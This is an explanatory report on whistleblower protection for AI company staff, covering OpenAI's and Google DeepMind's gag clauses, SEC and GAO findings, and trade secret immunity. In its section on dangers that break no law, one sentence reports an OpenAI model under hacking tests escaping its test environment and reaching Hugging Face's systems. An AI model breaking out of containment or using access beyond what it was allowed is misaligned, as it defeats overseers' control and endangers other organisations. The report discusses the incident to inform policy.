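# Whistleblower protection for employees of AI developers, and its conflict with trade secrets and competition with China

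## How whistleblower protection works and why lawmakers want it for AI

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish whistleblowers, the people, usually employees, who report wrongdoing or danger at work. Such punishment, called retaliation, can include dismissal, demotion, harassment or blacklisting, which keeps someone from finding another job in the same field. Most of these laws in the United States date from the 1970s or later, and they protect nuclear workers and airline staff, among others. Since 2024, US lawmakers have tried to extend this protection to employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Because these companies closely guard work that rivals at home and in China want, the effort has conflicted with trade secret law and raised concerns about national security.

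### What staff know and governments do not

When a frontier developer tests a model before release, its staff are the first to learn whether the model can help someone break into a computer network, how well the safeguards hold, and what has gone wrong so far. They also know how well the company protects the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Outsiders mostly know what the company chooses to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom appointed, cites an index that scored 14 major developers on their public disclosures in 2024. They averaged 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about what they did to reduce them. The working group could not tell whether leading developers used measures such as access controls and insider threat detection.

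When lawmakers took up whistleblower protection for AI workers, American law required almost no safety tests before release, outside audits or incident reports from AI companies, according to Bullock and Arnold (2025), *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. Members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills that mentioned AI since 2017. Fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), none of those created broad authority to regulate the technology. Federal incident reporting and independent audits were still only proposals in November 2026, when Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed them among the aims of a pending House bill. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found that the government also had no clear office to receive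 voluntary reports on what AI models can do. Employees were therefore one of the few remaining sources of information, as current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in their 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### The parts of a protection law

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer runs the safety tests on a new model and reports that it can be coaxed into planning and carrying out attacks on hospital computer networks. Her managers read the report, add a filter she knows is easy to get around, and release the model. She wants to tell someone in government. (Bullock and Arnold rest part of their argument on a similar hypothetical.) Whether she can do that without losing her job depends on how the law defines a protected disclosure, which is a report her employer may not punish her for making, and on what she can win if her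 employer punishes her anyway.

Many whistleblower statutes protect only employees. If the engineer worked instead for an outside evaluator, an independent organisation that the developer lets test its models, she might have no protection. The California working group observed that wider coverage increases accountability but also costs, since a company may have to build extra reporting channels for contractors and third parties. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* favours covering them because outside testers are well placed to notice new risks.

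Statutes differ most over what a person may report. Some protect only reports that the employer has broken a law, while others also protect reports of danger. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers government staff, protects evidence of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The railroad statute protects workers who report "a hazardous safety or security condition". Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, collect these wordings and recommend the 1989 act's for AI. That wording would probably cover the engineer's test report, which identifies one model and one kind of attack, but probably not a memo about what AI might do to humanity in the long run.

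Some reformers would also protect employees who report that a company has ignored its own safety rules. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin wants federal law to do this, and cites OpenAI's rushed testing of its GPT-4 Omni model in 2024 as a case such a law would have covered. Bullock and Arnold warn that if the law protected warnings about danger only when the company had broken its own policy, companies would have a reason to write weak policies. Luskin's proposal mostly avoids this problem because it would add broken policies to the list of protected subjects without making them a condition of protection. But a company with strict rules would still expose itself to more reports than a company with none.

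Protection depends as much on who receives a report as on its subject. The recipient can be a supervisor, the board, a regulator, a legislature, an outside group or the press. California's general whistleblower statute protects reports to a government agency or inside the company. If the engineer gave the same test report to a newspaper, she could not count on the statute's protection.

A whistleblower can be wrong and still be protected. The usual standard is reasonable belief, which means that someone with her knowledge would have had good grounds for the conclusion. Illinois uses "good faith belief", which emphasizes honesty. Under either standard, an engineer who ran the tests carefully but misjudged the result keeps her protection.

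Under the contributing-factor test, found in the aviation statute and elsewhere, a fired employee need only show that her report played some part in the dismissal, and the company must then justify it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal laws. Depending on the law, it can order an employer to give the job back and to pay lost wages, legal fees and damages. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a study by the audit office of Congress, reports that OSHA counted 891 outcomes in employees' favor in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 868 were settlements, and in only 23 had OSHA found reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated. In practice, then, a protection law mostly gives a dismissed employee a stronger bargaining position. It cannot keep her anonymous once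 she files a retaliation complaint, because OSHA has to identify her to examine what the employer did to her.

### Dangers that break no law

The engineer's employer may have done nothing illegal. Bullock and Arnold think a resourceful prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute to fit the facts after a disaster, but before one it is unclear whether any law has been broken. California's general whistleblower statute, which covers most people who work on frontier models in the United States, protects only reports of lawbreaking, so she could lose her job for a warning that nearly everyone would want her to give. SB 53, a California law for frontier developers in force since the beginning of 2026, narrows this gap, but only for the gravest risks.

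New technology tends to produce such gaps because courts and legislatures need years to decide how old rules apply to it. Bullock and Arnold give the example of the music-sharing service Napster, which started in 1999. The Supreme Court did not settle the legal position of its successors until 2005. In a more alarming recent case, an OpenAI model being tested for hacking skills broke out of the test environment through an unknown flaw and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body, and conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person.

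The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employees, though one would help those at AI companies. Congress has instead legislated sector by sector, including for nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000, and Wall Street in 2010. It has often acted in response to scandals, as when it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. An earlier overview, the Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law*, counted at least 18 federal statutes that protect some private-sector workers. These protections are often part of larger laws that regulate an industry, and Congress has passed no such law for AI.

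The statutes leave some odd gaps. Suppose the engineer's company also told the public that the model had passed its safety tests. The engineer might naturally report that to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. But FTC officials told GAO that the statutes OSHA enforces don't specifically protect the people who typically bring the commission information. State laws fill some of these gaps. Most of them, according to Sayidali and colleagues, cover only reports of illegal acts; New York's is an exception, and the Illinois statute also covers reports of dangers. Judges in many states forbid dismissals that violate a clear public policy, but an employee can seldom predict whether a court will decide that hers did.

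### Secrecy and the objections to disclosure

The engineer has probably signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal confidential information. When she leaves, the company may also ask her to accept a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, even using public facts. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but the specialists GAO interviewed said that broad NDAs still deter people because employees do not know which terms would fail in court. Some NDAs also require the signer to tell the employer about any contact with law enforcement. FTC officials described witnesses who declined to talk, or who talked only after alerting the company under investigation.

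Trade secret law binds the engineer even without a contract. A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Anyone who wrongly discloses one risks a lawsuit and sometimes prosecution, though since 2016 federal law has exempted certain confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking. Model weights and training methods clearly fit the definition, but the engineer's test report is a harder case. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 letter, separates trade secrets, which would let another organisation copy the system, from the much larger body of information that a company merely calls confidential. He puts internal discussions and safety systems that give no competitive edge in the larger group. By that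 standard, the engineer could report what the model did, when her managers learned of it and how they responded without revealing anything a rival could build with. The exact prompts that defeated the safeguards are more sensitive, but an official would need them to check her finding.

Companies resist disclosure for reasons that are easy to confuse. The most obvious is that they lose a trade secret as property once it becomes public, no matter who reads it. A developer that expects to lose its discoveries has less reason to pay for research.

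A narrower worry is that whistleblower protection could give domestic rivals an advantage. According to the Institute for Law & AI, if a carelessly written law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a competitor's employee and receive the competitor's weights and methods from them.

A ban on retaliation does not stop a company from training or selling anything, so the general argument against AI rules, that they could help China overtake American developers, has little force here. Theft and imitation are a stronger concern, because a public account of a dangerous capability could help a foreign power reproduce it. But employees are also the people who notice when a company guards its model weights badly, and reporting that would make theft harder.

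The risk to trade secrets depends largely on who receives the information. A secret keeps its value if an official holds it in confidence, because no competitor sees it. The California working group judged that companies could give sensitive commercial information to the government at little risk, provided that the government keeps it secure. Companies doubt that the information would be secure, and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* lists fear of leaks from poor security outside the company among the main barriers to reporting. This concern is most serious with China, because an office that collected test reports from every developer would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence.

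### A cheap source of information, and its limits

Bullock and Arnold defend whistleblower protection laws chiefly because the laws place little burden on companies. A company only has to refrain from punishing people who lawfully report, and need not file anything, delay a release or adopt a particular safety practice. In return, the government may learn of dangers it has no other way to find. Evidence from other fields partly supports this. Luskin reports that whistleblower tips account for about 70% of the civil money the United States recovered in fraud cases from 1987 to 2023, or nearly $53 billion. But many of those whistleblowers stood to receive a share, so the figure is weak evidence of what a ban on retaliation alone would bring in.

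Past cases help show why whistleblowers need protection. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample from public lists of well-known whistleblowers, with cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% were insiders. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and fear of it had weighed on more than 40%. The sample includes only people who spoke up, but a protection law is meant above all for those who stay silent, so the study cannot measure how many more people would come forward under such a law.

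Protection also has drawbacks beyond compliance duties. A reasonable-belief test deliberately protects some reports that turn out to be wrong, and an investigation can hurt a company that did nothing dangerous. Some whistleblowers also have ulterior motives. Saunders gives the examples of an employee who uses a forum for safety concerns to attack her manager, and another who puts unrelated trade secrets into a whistleblower form hoping they will leak. Beri and Baker found an apparent moral motive in at least 87% of their cases, which suggests that such people are a minority. However, they had to infer motives largely from interviews and press coverage, and they tried to correct for flattering accounts.

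Trust inside the company may also suffer. Managers who expect every blunt memo to reach a regulator could write fewer memos and show test results to fewer people, leaving fewer people able to notice a danger. But many whistleblowers seem to go outside only after their employer has failed to act, so a company that deals with internal warnings has less to fear. Half of those in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report internally, while more than 80% made their last one to an outsider.

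A government also has to be able to use the reports it receives. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, told GAO that just two people sent it more than 14,000 tips in fiscal year 2024. The SEC pays for useful tips, and an AI office that paid nothing would probably attract fewer bad ones. But the engineer's report would still need a reader who can tell a dangerous test result from a routine one, and Bullock and Arnold expect that by default there would be no clear chain of command to handle it. They propose a secure hotline or a dedicated office. Saunders would send each concern simultaneously to the company's board, any relevant regulator and a government body with technical expertise, even one that cannot regulate.

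## Contracts that silence former staff: OpenAI in 2024 and Google DeepMind in 2026

Few people outside OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, knew until May 2024 that it asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause with no end date and used equity they had already earned as leverage. In October 2026, two researchers who had resigned from Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, revealed a similar lifetime clause in its British contracts. Both companies backed down in part after the terms became public.

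### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

Like many start-ups, OpenAI gives its employees much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that they earn in stages. Once an employee has worked long enough to earn a portion, it has vested, and people in the technology industry regard it much like salary already paid. But in the spring of 2024 OpenAI was a private company, worth about $80 billion, so its staff could not sell their equity on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organises.

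People who resigned from OpenAI received termination papers, which the news site Vox obtained and published. Under a separation letter, they had to sign a general release, which gives up legal claims against the company, within 60 days to keep their vested equity. The papers also contained non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms. According to Futurism, which quotes Vox's first report, these barred signers from ever criticising OpenAI or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

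The ban on mentioning the agreement made the other terms more effective. A former employee who kept quiet could not explain why, so outsiders might assume she had no complaints. Colleagues who were thinking of leaving had no warning of what they would have to sign.

OpenAI also gave people little time to find a lawyer and make a decision that could involve millions of dollars. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, the company insisted on the deadline. It told a second, who wanted two more weeks, that refusing to sign could affect their equity and that this was "true for everyone". Under the agreement, the only payment for their silence was equity they already owned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

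One former employee hired a lawyer and declined to sign. OpenAI stopped telling him it could cancel his equity and instead told him he would be excluded from future tender offers. Exclusion can hurt almost as much as losing equity in a private company, because the holder might not be able to sell it for years. The change also let OpenAI say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

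OpenAI based both threats on the incorporation documents of the company that handles its equity. The documents gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. They also let it reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. This second power mattered most to whistleblowers still on staff, who could have lost their equity as well as their jobs if a report angered their managers.

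According to Vox, most people who left gave in and signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in 2024, refused, which put nearly $2 million at risk.

### What OpenAI withdrew and what it kept

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May 2024, the day after Vox's first report. He wrote that the company had never taken back vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the company's documents. Kwon's signature was on a separation letter that stated the 60-day rule in plain language, and Altman had signed the incorporation documents in April 2023.

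An executive may sign a contract without reading every clause. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its rival Anthropic, told a federal court in 2025 that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov's declaration accompanied a brief that 12 former employees filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Within days of the apology, OpenAI promised never to cancel vested equity, whatever people had or hadn't signed, and to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the clauses they had already signed, except where OpenAI had promised not to criticise them either. Kokotajlo could therefore keep his equity and still criticise the company, but the exception left an unknown number of people bound.

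OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. In July 2024 five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Altman about safety and employee agreements, according to ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024). They asked whether OpenAI would give up the power to keep critics out of these sales. Kwon replied that the company had never cancelled vested equity, but did not say whether it would give up that power.

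According to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, Anthropic also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raise safety concerns. That promise is narrower than OpenAI's release, because someone still has to decide which criticisms count as safety concerns.

### The right-to-warn letter

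In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns;
- to support a culture in which staff can criticise the company openly, including to regulators and the public;
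- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The request about confidential information went well beyond what OpenAI had conceded in May. The company had released people from a promise not to criticise it, but a former employee still could not publish the results of an internal safety test. The signers wanted companies to tolerate such a breach as a last resort. They accepted some limits, and Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* describes the four principles as applying "as confidentiality allows". The letter's principles are voluntary, and an employee could not enforce a company's commitment to them in court without a contract or statute behind it.

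### The complaint to the SEC

One or more anonymous OpenAI employees instead complained about the contracts to the SEC in June 2024. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed up with a letter to its chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. The SEC has no special responsibility for AI, but its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede reports of possible securities violations to the agency. The whistleblowers could therefore challenge the contracts without showing that any AI system was dangerous.

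Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, sets out the alleged violations. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. Employees had to get the company's consent before sharing confidential information with federal authorities, keep the agreements themselves secret, and waive the payments Congress created to reward whistleblowers. The firm wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with an NDA, make the company tell past and current staff about their rights, and fine it for all the improper agreements.

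Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has campaigned against restrictive NDAs for more than a decade, asked Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and requested copies of the new agreements (Grassley, 2024). He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023, and how many times employees had requested its permission to disclose information to federal authorities. Even a handful of such requests would suggest that staff believed they needed permission.

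OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois responded through the press that the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency, and that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions in May. But Grassley's staff had been asking for the agreements since July, and his office told reporters that OpenAI had not yet provided them, according to the Press Herald. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to his questions since then.

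There is also no public sign that the SEC acted on the complaint. Kohn said in July 2024 that the agency had responded, but The Washington Post could not establish whether it had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). In the more than two years since, the SEC has announced no penalty against OpenAI over the agreements. It may have looked into them and closed the matter without an announcement.

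The SEC does punish other companies for similar contracts, so the whistleblowers' legal theory was an ordinary one. GAO counts 32 SEC enforcement actions over efforts to impede reporting between 2011 and November 2024. Eleven came in fiscal year 2024, the most in any year, and the largest penalty was $18 million. The SEC was still enforcing the rule in May 2026, when it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing (Morrison Foerster, *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026*, 2026).

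### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

OpenAI presented its terms to employees when they left. Google DeepMind put the restriction in agreements that staff in Britain signed while they worked there, so it bound people who had no plans to leave.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC on 21 October 2026 that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. She said her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month over the military work, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. Kirsch objected that it made no exception for protected disclosures. He said he had formally raised the problem in September and nothing had changed.

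Current employees then checked their contracts, and some found the same words. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later a spokesperson said that Google had removed the post-employment part from new hires' contracts.

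This did not change existing contracts, and new hires still may not disparage the company while they work for it. Staff quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* want Google to delete the clause from current contracts too. They have good reason to ask, because a company can reverse an internal announcement much more easily than a signed amendment, and people who left years ago may never have heard of the announcement.

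Part of the clause was already void under section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, which cancels any term in a worker's agreement with an employer to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. For a disclosure to be protected, the worker must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several listed failures, which include crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health or safety. If the engineer whose tests showed that a model could help attack hospitals worked in London, her report would probably qualify even if her employer had broken no law. She would face stricter conditions if she went to the press than if she reported to her employer or a regulator.

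Section 43J leaves the rest of the clause in force. Liguori objected to a classified Pentagon deal and to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon have with the Israeli government. Google answered that it reviews such contracts against its own policies. Her criticism is largely a moral judgement about work the company acknowledges, so it may not point to any of the listed failures. The same may be true of an employee whose only complaint is that Google is developing AI too fast. The clause is therefore most enforceable against general criticism, which reveals the least about how a system works.

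California's Silenced No More Act, which GAO describes in an appendix, is a comparable rule. Since 2022 it has barred employers from using exit agreements to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and it requires any non-disparagement clause to state that exception. The act would help an OpenAI employee who wanted to talk about harassment, but it would not clearly help one who wanted to describe a dangerous model when no law had been broken.

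### Why a clause that courts would reject still deters

One DeepMind employee doubted that the lifetime ban was enforceable and concluded that it was meant "to basically intimidate people". GAO's March 2026 study helps explain why such a clause can do so. Lori Trahan, one of the two House members who requested the study, had joined Senator Elizabeth Warren in questioning OpenAI about its treatment of whistleblowers, according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024).

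From June 2024 to March 2026, GAO reviewed documents and interviewed officials at four federal agencies: the SEC, the FTC, OSHA and the Internal Revenue Service. It also spoke to six organisations that help whistleblowers or advise employers. Because GAO chose these organisations for their experience rather than at random, and did not try to count the people who stay silent because of an NDA, the study is better evidence of how these contracts deter people than of how many they deter.

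Employees often cannot tell which terms a court would reject, and most of the specialists criticised NDAs that fail to state which reporting channels remain open. An employee has to pay a lawyer to find out which terms are enforceable, and two of the specialists named legal fees as a separate deterrent. An employer can also sue to enforce a weak NDA, and the employee has to pay for her defence even if she wins. Some people also fear blacklisting.

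A rough calculation shows how equity adds to this. Suppose a former employee owns $2 million in vested equity and thinks there is a one in ten chance that the company could lawfully cancel it. Speaking out then has an expected cost of $200,000, before legal fees, and she usually gains nothing from it personally. She may keep quiet even though she believes the contract is probably void.

FTC officials added that when an NDA requires people to tell their employer about contact with investigators, the company can prepare its answers and shape testimony early in the investigation.

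Government agencies have done little about these contracts. Of the four in the study, only the SEC reported taking direct action against restrictive NDAs. OSHA will not approve the settlement of a retaliation complaint if the terms stop the employee from going to the government in future. The FTC's competition bureau said in a 2023 memo that contracts which impede its investigations are unenforceable, but an employee who never consults a lawyer is unlikely to hear of it. If an engineer is worried about a dangerous model and her concern has no link to securities law, probably no federal agency would penalise her employer for a restrictive NDA. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would ban contracts that waive the right to report.

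### What the companies' own policies allow

Some AI companies have written policies on how employees can raise concerns, and OpenAI's is the best documented. In April 2024 the company opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) also lets staff go to their manager, human resources or the legal team. OpenAI states that employees may also report to government agencies, such as the SEC, two federal labour agencies and the California attorney general. All four enforce existing laws, and none was set up to judge whether an AI model is dangerous.

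A newer version of OpenAI's policy separates AI safety concerns from misconduct and has a section on how the company handles them. It also has a section on external reporting and an appendix for different countries. *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, by Drew, notes that Anthropic had taken similar steps first, and that laws in California and the European Union now require protections for whistleblowers at AI companies. These laws may have prompted the newer policies as much as the embarrassment of 2024 did.

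Other companies have disclosed much less. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it has a policy but does not publish it because it applies only to xAI employees. That is a poor reason for secrecy, since a regulator or a prospective employee might well want to know whether xAI's staff may speak to the government.

Google responded publicly to the DeepMind protest by saying that staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through internal channels, but it did not say what they may tell anyone else. AIWI has described OpenAI as the only AI company with a published whistleblowing policy. That statement is undated and may predate Anthropic's changes, but if Google DeepMind and Meta still have not published their policies, outsiders cannot check what either company lets its staff report to a regulator.

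Even a good internal policy protects an employee less than a statute does. AIWI points out that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they explicitly say so, and that American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss people at will. It also cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This suggests that an internal hotline offers limited safety, a concern that became more pressing when OpenAI dismissed safety staff in 2026. The figure does not prove that internal reports are riskier than external ones, because if most employees go to their employer first, they will also make up most of the retaliation cases.

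### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have real secrets, and some insiders are willing to take them. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. Criminal law already covers conduct like this, but a confidentiality agreement also lets the company sue and makes clear to honest employees what they must protect. Without one, managers might share safety results with fewer colleagues. ITPro Today reported that OpenAI has also cited AI's importance to American competitiveness and national security.

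Non-disparagement clauses need a different defence, because a person can criticise a company without revealing any secret. The usual one is that they protect the company's reputation. The public tends to assume that a former employee knows what she is talking about, and the company may be unable to rebut her without disclosing confidential details. A mutual clause can also help settle a dispute, particularly if the employee has a lawyer and receives extra money for signing. Under OpenAI's standard exit papers, departing staff received only what they already owned in return for signing. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since dropped the clause from their standard agreements, which suggests that a frontier developer can manage without it.

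The confidentiality terms are harder to give up, because a report on how a model's safeguards failed is evidence of a danger but may also help a rival or an attacker. A company could keep these terms but remove much of their deterrent effect by listing in the contract the agencies to which staff may report. The specialists GAO interviewed objected mainly to NDAs without such a list.

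## Trade secrets: what the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets an employee report

Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act in 2016 mainly so that companies could bring trade secret cases in federal court. The act also grants immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report suspected lawbreaking. This immunity applies in every industry, including AI.

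### Where the immunity came from

Before 2016, courts sometimes excused a person who disclosed a trade secret in the public interest. The outcome depended on the kind of information, the purpose of the disclosure and how the person had obtained the secret. Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) that this test was too unclear to rely on and that most potential whistleblowers had never heard of it. Meanwhile, more companies were suing whistleblowers and their lawyers for breaking NDAs.

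Menell (2017), in *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection*, proposed protecting disclosures to people who already have a duty to keep secrets, such as lawyers, who owe their clients confidentiality, and federal officials, who face penalties for leaking trade secrets. Congressional staff read an early draft, and an amendment by Senators Leahy and Grassley added the idea to the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee backed it unanimously in January 2016.

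### The immunity clause by clause

Section 7 of the *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* added an immunity to the federal criminal code, at 18 U.S.C. 1833(b). It protects individuals from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official. They must do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". They can disclose the secret to an official directly or indirectly, for example through their lawyer.

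An employee may report to a government official outside the agency that enforces the law in question. The exception that Congress replaced in 2016 covered only reports to a government body with authority over the violation. The change helps AI employees because the official who best understands a dangerous model may work in an office that cannot bring a case. The act also covers reports of a "suspected" violation, so the employee does not have to prove that anyone broke the law, but it does not define how strong the employee's grounds must be.

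A separate clause protects a person who discloses a trade secret in a complaint or other document in a lawsuit or other proceeding, if she files the document under seal, which keeps it out of the public record. An employee who reports a suspected violation and sues her employer for retaliating may also give the secret to her lawyer and use it in court. She must file every document that contains it under seal and otherwise disclose it only if the court orders her to.

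An employer's contract with an employee, contractor or consultant that governs trade secrets or other confidential information must include a notice of the immunity or refer to a company policy on reporting suspected violations. This requirement applies to contracts signed or updated after the act took effect on 11 May 2016.

An employer that leaves out the notice can still sue, but it cannot recover its legal fees or exemplary damages from that employee. Exemplary damages are an extra award, of up to twice the ordinary damages, for wilful and malicious conduct. If a disclosure cost a company $1 million, leaving out the notice would cut the most it could win, apart from fees, from $3 million to $1 million. IPWatchdog's *Strategies for Complying with the Notice Provisions* (2016) points out that the act imposes no fine. The article's sample wording says only that employees "may be entitled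 to immunity" in limited circumstances and refers them to the company's policy, so someone who read just the contract would not learn that she could talk to a lawyer.

### What the immunity leaves out

For AI employees, the most serious gap in the immunity is that it does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. If the engineer in the hospital example reports only that a model can help attackers, and her employer has violated no statute, the immunity does not apply, even if she tells a single official in strict confidence. Freedom to Tinker's *The Defend Trade Secrets Act and Whistleblowers* (2016) raised the same objection shortly before the act passed, citing the Panama Papers, a huge leak about offshore finance in which much of the scandalous conduct was legal. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would forbid retaliation for some warnings of this kind, but the trade secret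 immunity would still require a suspected violation. Laws such as California's SB 53 reduce the gap indirectly, because they create new legal duties that an employee can suspect a developer of breaking.

The immunity also does not cover disclosures to journalists, the public or outside evaluators. An employee who sends an evaluator more than the developer has agreed to share takes a legal risk. The immunity does cover any "individual", including an evaluator's staff, so a contractor who finds evidence of lawbreaking while testing a model can take it to an official. The evaluator as an organisation probably cannot use the immunity.

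The Act's immunity does not cover disclosures to foreign officials. An engineer in San Francisco who wrote to a European regulator would need another defence, though European law has a wider exception for disclosures in the public interest.

The act does not require officials to read the reports they receive. Limiting reports to officials and lawyers makes sense only if officials want the information and act on it, and Freedom to Tinker doubted that they always would. It argued that the press is often the only way for the public to learn what an institution is doing.

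Companies have the opposite complaint. IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* (2020) exaggerates when it says a whistleblower could reveal valuable secrets "and the company would have no recourse". An employee has no immunity for showing the secret to anyone the Act does not list, and judges can order her to hand over her copies while a case is pending.

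The final clause preserves liability for acts that are otherwise illegal, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". The immunity therefore does not cover breaking into a colleague's account to find evidence. Freedom to Tinker warned that an employer could use the clause to cancel the whole protection by limiting access in a contract and then treating any breach as unlawful access.

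### How courts have applied it

Plaintiffs filed more than 1,500 trade secret cases in federal district courts in 2025, a record, according to Steptoe's *Trade Secret Litigation Shows No Signs of Slowing*. Only a handful of published rulings deal with the whistleblower immunity, and much of their disagreement is about when in a lawsuit a judge should apply it. An employee avoids most of the cost of the lawsuit if the judge applies the immunity at the start, but may spend years defending a lawful disclosure if the judge waits for evidence.

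The earliest reported ruling went against the employee. Timothy Loftus was a director at Unum, an insurer. In September 2016, days after the company's lawyers interviewed him for an internal investigation of its claims practices, he carried several boxes of documents and a laptop out of the office after hours. He returned the laptop but gave the documents to his lawyer, who told Unum that they might be evidence in government inquiries. Unum sued, and in December 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because the judge could not tell from Unum's complaint what Loftus had taken, whether all of it had gone to his lawyer, or whether he planned to use it for anything else.

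The judge also ordered Loftus and his lawyer to deliver the documents to the court, destroy their copies, and give nothing to any third party without permission. Menell criticised the decision in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). In his view, Congress had granted immunity from suit, and the judge had reduced it to a defence that the employee must prove. The order seemed to stop Loftus from giving the documents even to the government. Menell would have dismissed the claim once the employee swore that he had disclosed the documents only as the act allows, unless the company had concrete evidence to the contrary.

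Menell is right about the purpose of the act, but a court ruling on a motion to dismiss has to accept the facts in the complaint, which Unum had written. Foley's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* suggests that Loftus might have won if he had first filed an answer with his own account and then asked for judgment. According to PacerMonitor (2016), the case closed in February 2017, less than three months after the ruling, so the court had little time to gather the missing facts.

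In 2018 a California court ruled similarly in *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor*. The employer was investigating Bodor for overstating her hours when she forwarded confidential documents to her personal email and deleted files from her work computer. She claimed immunity because she had complained to a state licensing board. The judge could not tell whether she had complained in confidence, and let the case continue.

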